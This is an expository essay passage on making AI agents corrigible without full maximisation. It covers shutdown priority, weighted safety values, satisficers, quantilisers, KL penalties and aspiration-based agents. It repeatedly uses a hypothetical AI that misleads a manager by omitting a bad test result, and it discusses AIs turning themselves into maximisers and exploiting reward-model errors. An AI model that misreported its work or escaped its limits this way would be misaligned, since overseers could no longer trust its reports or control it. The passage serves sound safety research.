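Benavoli and colleagues raise the problem for rules such as "do not kill". Driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so an AI that gave this rule lexical priority might refuse to take the car to fetch a coffee. They think shutdown is easier, because the instruction is fairly clear and people can prepare for its effects, as airlines do by having a qualified pilot ready to take over from the autopilot. This is a reasonable answer to doubts about what the command means or whether obeying it is safe, but it doesn't help with the robot in the depot, which understands the command perfectly and is uncertain only about whether it will miss it.

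This difficulty doesn't arise in their model, because the AI chooses whether to comply and its choice always takes effect. Designers could copy this by scoring only whether the AI deliberately disobeys a command it has received. Both of the robot's options would then score 1, and it would go out and make its deliveries. But it would have no reason to repair a broken aerial, just as the AI with utility indifference had no reason to fit its machines with brakes.

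Ignoring small differences brings back an older problem. Suppose the robot treats two chances of obeying as equal if they differ by no more than 0.1 percentage points.

| Route | Chance of obeying | Deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| A | 99.90% | 1 |
| B | 99.84% | 2 |
| C | 99.78% | 3 |

It prefers B to A and C to B, because the routes in each pair count as equally obedient, and B allows more deliveries than A, and C more than B. But it prefers A to C, because the difference in obedience between those two is too large to ignore. Its preferences are circular, and a money pump could exploit them.

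A fixed standard avoids the circle. The robot could treat every action with at least a 99.9% chance of obedience as good enough, and choose among those by number of deliveries. The risks would still add up. If it took a separate 0.1% risk a thousand times, it would have about a 63% chance of disobeying at least once.

### Large but finite weights

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, ranks five goals: deferring to people, keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. He calls the ranking lexicographic, but his AI maximises a weighted sum of the five scores. The weights are finite and the task score has an upper limit, so the AI still satisfies continuity.

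The weights have to be far enough apart that lower goals can't outweigh a higher one. Suppose truthfulness scores either +1 or −1, with a weight of 6. Avoiding irreversible effects scores between −1 and 0, with a weight of 5, and the task scores between −1 and 1, with a weight of 1. A lie lowers the total by 12 points and can gain at most 5 + 2 = 7 from the two lower goals, so the AI tells the truth.

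Finite weights also solve the problem of tiny probabilities. A one in a million chance of saying something false lowers this AI's expected score by only 0.000012 points, which a modest improvement in its work can outweigh. Nayebi proves that, in a single round of a version of the off-switch game, an AI with suitable weights always waits for approval, leaves the off-switch alone and says only true things. It does this even if the person often makes mistakes, because waiting itself adds to its score. In the original game, the AI deferred only if it expected the person's decision to be good enough.

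The guarantee is much weaker over many rounds. Nayebi's conditions require the penalty for a violation now to exceed anything the AI could gain in all later rounds, including later points for deference and honesty. Given his conditions on the weights, this requirement can be met only if the AI values each round less than a tenth as much as the one before. An AI that discounts later rounds less might tell one lie now to prevent several later. Strict lexical priority has the same weakness if the AI adds up its obedience or honesty over time, because the ranking only prevents trades between different goals.

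Nayebi's truthfulness score also depends only on whether the AI's statements are true. If the AI leaves the bad test out of its report and the rest is accurate, it gets full marks for honesty, and it gets full marks for deference if it then waits for the manager's approval. To prove that the AI benefits people, Nayebi assumes that the person is vigilant, meaning that she shuts it down whenever she knows enough to see that she should. A vigilant manager can still approve a bad plan because nobody told her about the test.

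## Agents that do not maximise

An AI that always takes the highest-scoring option tends to exploit whatever its designers forgot to score, for example by writing an accurate report that leaves out a bad test result. Some researchers would keep the imperfect utility function but change how the AI uses it, so that it does not seek the highest score.

### Accepting anything good enough

The economist Herbert Simon described one such rule, satisficing, in the 1950s. A satisficer sets a threshold and accepts any option whose expected utility reaches it. In the manager's case, the honest report has an expected utility of 76 for the AI and the misleading one 90. If the threshold is 70, both reports are acceptable, and the rule doesn't determine which one the AI will send. If the threshold is 80, only the misleading report is acceptable, so a satisficer would mislead her, as a maximiser would.

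A satisficer needs another rule to choose between options that meet its threshold. Turner and Tadepalli assume that it picks one at random, and they prove that it still tends to keep its options open. Suppose a game of Pac-Man can end in death, a cherry or an apple, worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. A maximiser survives under four of the six possible orders. A satisficer with a threshold of 3 always survives under the two orders that make death worth 0, and survives half the time under the other four. Averaged over the six orders, both agents survive two-thirds of the time.

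MIRI's *New paper: "Quantilizers"* (2015) points out that a satisficer might also build a maximiser to do its work, because maximising is a very effective way to reach a threshold. The satisficer might instead turn itself into a maximiser. If any option reaches the threshold, this one usually will too, provided the change takes few resources. A satisficer has no particular reason to prefer this to other options that reach the threshold, but it has no reason to avoid it either.

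### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a more exact rule in a 2016 paper. Her agent, a quantiliser, needs a utility function, a fraction q and a base distribution D. The base distribution gives the probability that some trusted source, such as a careful employee, would take each action. The quantiliser then chooses as follows:

1. It ranks the actions by expected utility.
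2. It keeps the best ones, until together they make up a fraction q of the probability in D.
3. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to their probabilities in D.

Each action the agent keeps therefore has probability D(a)/q, except that the lowest-ranked one may have less if only part of its probability fits into the fraction. With q = 1, the agent copies the trusted source. As q shrinks towards 0, the agent approaches a maximiser limited to actions the source might take.

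This rule limits how much harm the agent can do. Let c(a) be the expected harm from action a, which is never negative, and let Q(a) be the probability that the quantiliser takes it. Since Q(a) is never more than D(a)/q,

Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) × c(a)

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times what the trusted source would cause. This bound holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful or why.

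Taylor also proved that no other rule with this guarantee achieves a higher expected utility. If a rule made some action more than 1/q times as likely as the source does, and all the harm came from that action, the rule would break the guarantee. A rule that keeps the guarantee therefore maximises expected utility by making the best actions 1/q times as likely as the source does, and a quantiliser does this.

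The guarantee also limits the chance that a quantiliser builds a maximiser. If the employee would build one to do the job once in a million times, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 would do so at most once in 100,000.

### The manager's case with a quantiliser

Suppose the employee's reports mislead the manager 1% of the time. With q = 0.1, the guarantee means the AI misleads her at most 10% of the time. If there are only two possible reports, it misleads her exactly 10% of the time, because the misleading report ranks first and fills a tenth of the top 10%.

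The table shows what happens at other values of q. The last column assumes that each misleading report also does the company 50 units of harm that the AI's utility function leaves out.

| q | Chance of misleading her | Expected utility | Expected utility minus hidden harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 76.1 | 75.6 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 76.3 | 75.3 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 77.4 | 72.4 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 90 | 40 |

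In this example, the quantiliser beats the employee only by misleading the manager more often, so the company would do better to copy the employee. Quantilising is more useful when honest reports vary in quality. If at least a tenth of the employee's reports were honest and worth more than 90, perhaps because he had fixed the fault first, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 would never mislead the manager.

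A simple way to approximate a quantiliser is to draw several drafts from the base distribution and send the best. With ten drafts, no report can become more than ten times as likely as it was under the base distribution. If 1% of drafts are misleading, the chance that at least one of the ten is misleading is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%.

### When the guarantee is worth little

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilising to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The comparison assumes that somebody already has a good distribution of actions to sample from. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* notes that nobody knows how to write down a distribution that never produces a bad action, however often one samples from it, and suggests training a model on what people do. But people mislead one another, and if the trusted employee misled his manager 10% of the time,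 a quantiliser with q = 0.1 might do so every time without exceeding the limit.

A uniform distribution over options can work in simple settings. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) considers an agent that receives a false reward in some states. The agent wanders until it has visited every state, then settles at random in one where it saw a high reward. Its average loss is close to zero if the states with false rewards are a small enough fraction of the total. This wouldn't work for writing reports, because nearly all random strings of words are gibberish, and letting a powerful AI try everything once would be reckless.

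Even with a good source, a quantiliser can cause a lot of expected harm if the source's ordinary actions have large effects. Suppose that 1% of the employee's actions each do 1,000 units of unscored harm and another 1% each do 1,000 units of unscored good. The harm and good cancel out on average when the employee acts, but a quantiliser's top tenth might include all the harmful actions and none of the good ones, for an average loss of 100 units per action.

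Repeated choices weaken the guarantee further. Suppose a scheme succeeds only if three reports in a row mislead the manager, and the employee would send three such reports by chance once in a million times. An AI that quantilises each report separately, with q = 0.1, would do so once in a thousand times, which makes the scheme a thousand times as likely. Designers can restore the tenfold limit by treating all three reports as a single choice, but the AI then picks only from the best tenth of the employee's three-report sequences. If they treated a year of reports as a single choice, the AI could do no better over the year than the employee would in his best one year in ten.

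Difficult tasks need a very small q. *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* gives the example of an AI that can solve sudoku puzzles, but not in the way a person does. When it imitates a person's attempts, it rarely gets the answer right. If one imitation in a million succeeds, a quantiliser based on those imitations needs a q of about a millionth to succeed reliably, and its expected harm could then be a million times that of just imitating the person.

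One suggestion is to discard the top of the ranking as well, in case the highest scores come from tricks. In the manager's case, discarding the top 1% would remove every misleading report. According to *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?*, this is fine for a task like stacking blocks. For a hard task, though, the discarded actions may be the only ones that work.

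Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, compared quantilising with imitating and maximising under different kinds of error in the score. Quantilising has the best guarantee if the score may greatly overstate an action's value but never understates it by much. In the reverse case, either imitating or maximising has a better guarantee. If the score may be wrong by any amount in either direction, only imitating has any guarantee.

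Carey also tested quantilisers in three simulated games. In one, a robot was supposed to hop forwards, but its score measured how far it leaned. An agent trained to maximise this score leaned forward and fell over. Quantilisers did better than maximisers in all three games, but a quantiliser clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping game, with q = 0.01. Quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only game in which the guarantee applied. They only approximated the rule in the theorem, because they had to learn from a limited set of recorded games.

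### The penalty used in training language models

Companies already use a related limit when they train language models on people's preferences. They first train a reward model to predict which answers people will like. They then train the language model to earn a high predicted reward, with a penalty for departing from a reference model, usually the same model before this training. The language model's distribution over answers, P, should maximise

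(expected reward) − β × Σ P(x) × log(P(x)/P₀(x))

Here P₀ is the reference model's distribution and β sets the strength of the penalty. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far P has moved from P₀. The best P makes each answer's probability proportional to

P₀(x) × e^(U(x)/β)

where U(x) is the answer's reward.

*Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* shows that the KL penalty and the quantiliser belong to one family. The KL penalty depends on the average of log(P(x)/P₀(x)), while a quantiliser results from penalising only the largest value. The KL penalty therefore lets a few answers become enormously more likely, as long as the average stays low.

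In the manager's case, suppose that the reference model misleads her 1% of the time and β = 10. Training with the KL penalty raises this to about 4%. If the reward model wrongly scores the misleading report at 190 instead of 90, training raises it to 99.9%. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 misleads her 10% of the time with either score, because it uses the scores only to rank the reports.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines when the KL penalty prevents this kind of failure. The reward is written as U = V + X, where V is the answer's true value and X is the reward model's error. The result depends on whether the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. If it is, huge errors are rare but still likely enough that the penalty does not rule them out.

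For example, suppose the reference model's chance of giving an answer with a reward above t is 1/t³. A reward above 1,000 then has a probability of one in a billion. Raising that probability to 1% adds more than 10 to the average reward, with a KL divergence of only about 0.15. Raising the chance of a reward above a million to one in 100,000 also adds more than 10, but with a divergence of about 0.0003. By favouring even rarer answers with higher rewards, the model can get an arbitrarily high average reward while its divergence from the reference model approaches zero. If the extra reward is all error, its answers are no better than the reference model's.

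By contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and true value has no upper limit, then the best policy's true value grows without limit as developers weaken the penalty. This can fail if the error isn't independent of the true value. Suppose the reward model scores very good and very bad answers exactly right, and makes large errors only on mediocre ones. Its highest scores then go to overrated mediocre answers, so choosing only the top scorers yields mediocre answers, even though the errors average zero.

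Kwa and colleagues also examined an agent that picks at random from the answers scoring above a threshold, as a quantiliser does when its base distribution is the reference model. If the error in the score is independent of the true value and has a heavy enough tail compared with the true value's, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true value back to the reference model's. A smaller q raises the threshold, so it can make a quantiliser less useful even when no answer is dangerous.

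They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, mostly by scoring tens of thousands of texts. Most of the scores roughly followed a bell curve, which is light-tailed, although one model's scores for random text were ambiguous. They also searched for texts with extreme scores, but found none that a language model could use to gain much reward with only a small KL divergence. A model that produced the highest-scoring text 1% of the time would have raised its average reward by less than 0.03, with a KL divergence of about 13.

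This is reassuring about those two models, but they were small, and the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts. Rewards based on results may behave differently. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, for example, so a trading AI's reward probably would be too. Developers could cap the reward, but the AI would then ignore the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one. Marklund and colleagues proved that some limited amount of optimisation does good, but developers still have to find that amount.

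### Aiming for a range

Jobst Heitzig and colleagues give an AI a target to hit instead of a quantity to maximise. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) defines this target, called an aspiration, as a set of acceptable averages. An aspiration can cover several measures at once. For example, an AI could aim to buy ten pieces of fruit in total for at most a euro each.

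The simplest case has one measure and one target value. Suppose a robot should average 20 deliveries, and it can plan for any average from 10 to 30 if it drives into town. Its target is halfway along that range. When it arrives, it finds either a traffic jam, where it can average 0 to 20, or clear roads, where it can average 20 to 40. The robot keeps its target halfway along the new range, so it aims for 10 in the jam and 30 on clear roads. If both are equally likely, it still averages 20.

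The robot then chooses its next action, which is the main step of the algorithm:

1. It picks any action it likes, for instance because the action seems safe. In the jam, it might pick the back streets, where it can average up to 6 deliveries.
2. If that action can't meet the target alone, it picks another that errs in the opposite direction, such as the main road, where it averages at least 12.
3. It chooses between them at random, with probabilities that bring the average back to the target. Here it takes the back streets a third of the time and aims for 6, and takes the main road two-thirds of the time and aims for 12, since 6/3 + 2 × 12/3 = 10.
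4. It remembers the target that goes with its chosen action and repeats the process.

When the target is a range, the robot moves and shrinks the range as it goes, so that the overall average stays inside.

According to *Aspiration-based designs 2*, the single-value version provably meets its target whenever the target is feasible. Dima and colleagues prove the same for several measures. This requires that there are finitely many situations and available actions, that the AI never returns to an earlier situation, and that it knows how likely each action is to lead to each result. Planning time grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions between situations. One preparatory step has no proven time limit, but it was fast in tests on small random environments. Those tests measured computation and don't show whether such an agent would behave safely.

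The proof also concerns only averages, and a robot that is equally likely to make no deliveries or 40 averages 20. Dima and colleagues therefore suggest that the AI use its freedom in choosing actions to favour steadier results, stay close to a default way of behaving, or avoid situations from which it could throw the world into disorder. They advise against fully optimising any of these, since that could bring back the problems of maximising.

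In the manager's case, an AI that aims for an average between 70 and 80 can always send the honest report. It can also mislead her up to 29% of the time, so how honest it is depends on its other criteria. If she asks for an average of at least 80, it must mislead her at least 29% of the time, because honesty is worth only 76. An ambitious target can therefore require dishonesty even from an AI that never tries to maximise anything.

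### Pressure to maximise

A common objection is that such limits won't last, because a capable AI will modify itself into a maximiser and competition will reward companies that let it. The coherence argument, on which departures from maximising leave an agent open to avoidable losses, gives some support to the claim about self-modification. But the three designs differ in how likely they are to make this change. A satisficer has no built-in reason to avoid becoming a maximiser. A quantiliser will rarely become one if its trusted source rarely would. An aspiration-based agent that can already meet its target gains nothing from a successor that would overshoot it. However, if developers tell this agent to make *sure* of landing in its target range, it will be maximising a probability, and might take extreme actions for a little more certainty.

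Developers could also undo a quantiliser's limit without meaning to. Suppose a company trains its next base distribution on the reports that a quantiliser with q = 0.1 has sent. The old distribution misled the manager 1% of the time, and the new one does so 10% of the time. The next quantiliser, also with q = 0.1, then misleads her every time, just as a single quantiliser with q = 0.01 would have done using the old distribution.

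Competition adds to this pressure because optimising harder is easy. A company that draws 100 drafts instead of ten raises the chance of sending a misleading report from 9.6% to 63%, and the reports score better. If the company counted the 50 units of harm from each misleading report, it would prefer the employee's 75.6 to the maximiser's 40, and competition would favour restraint. But when the harm falls on someone else or goes unnoticed, competition favours maximising. Manipulation often goes unnoticed, so a company that compares AI systems by how often managers approve their plans may well choose the system that misleads managers most.
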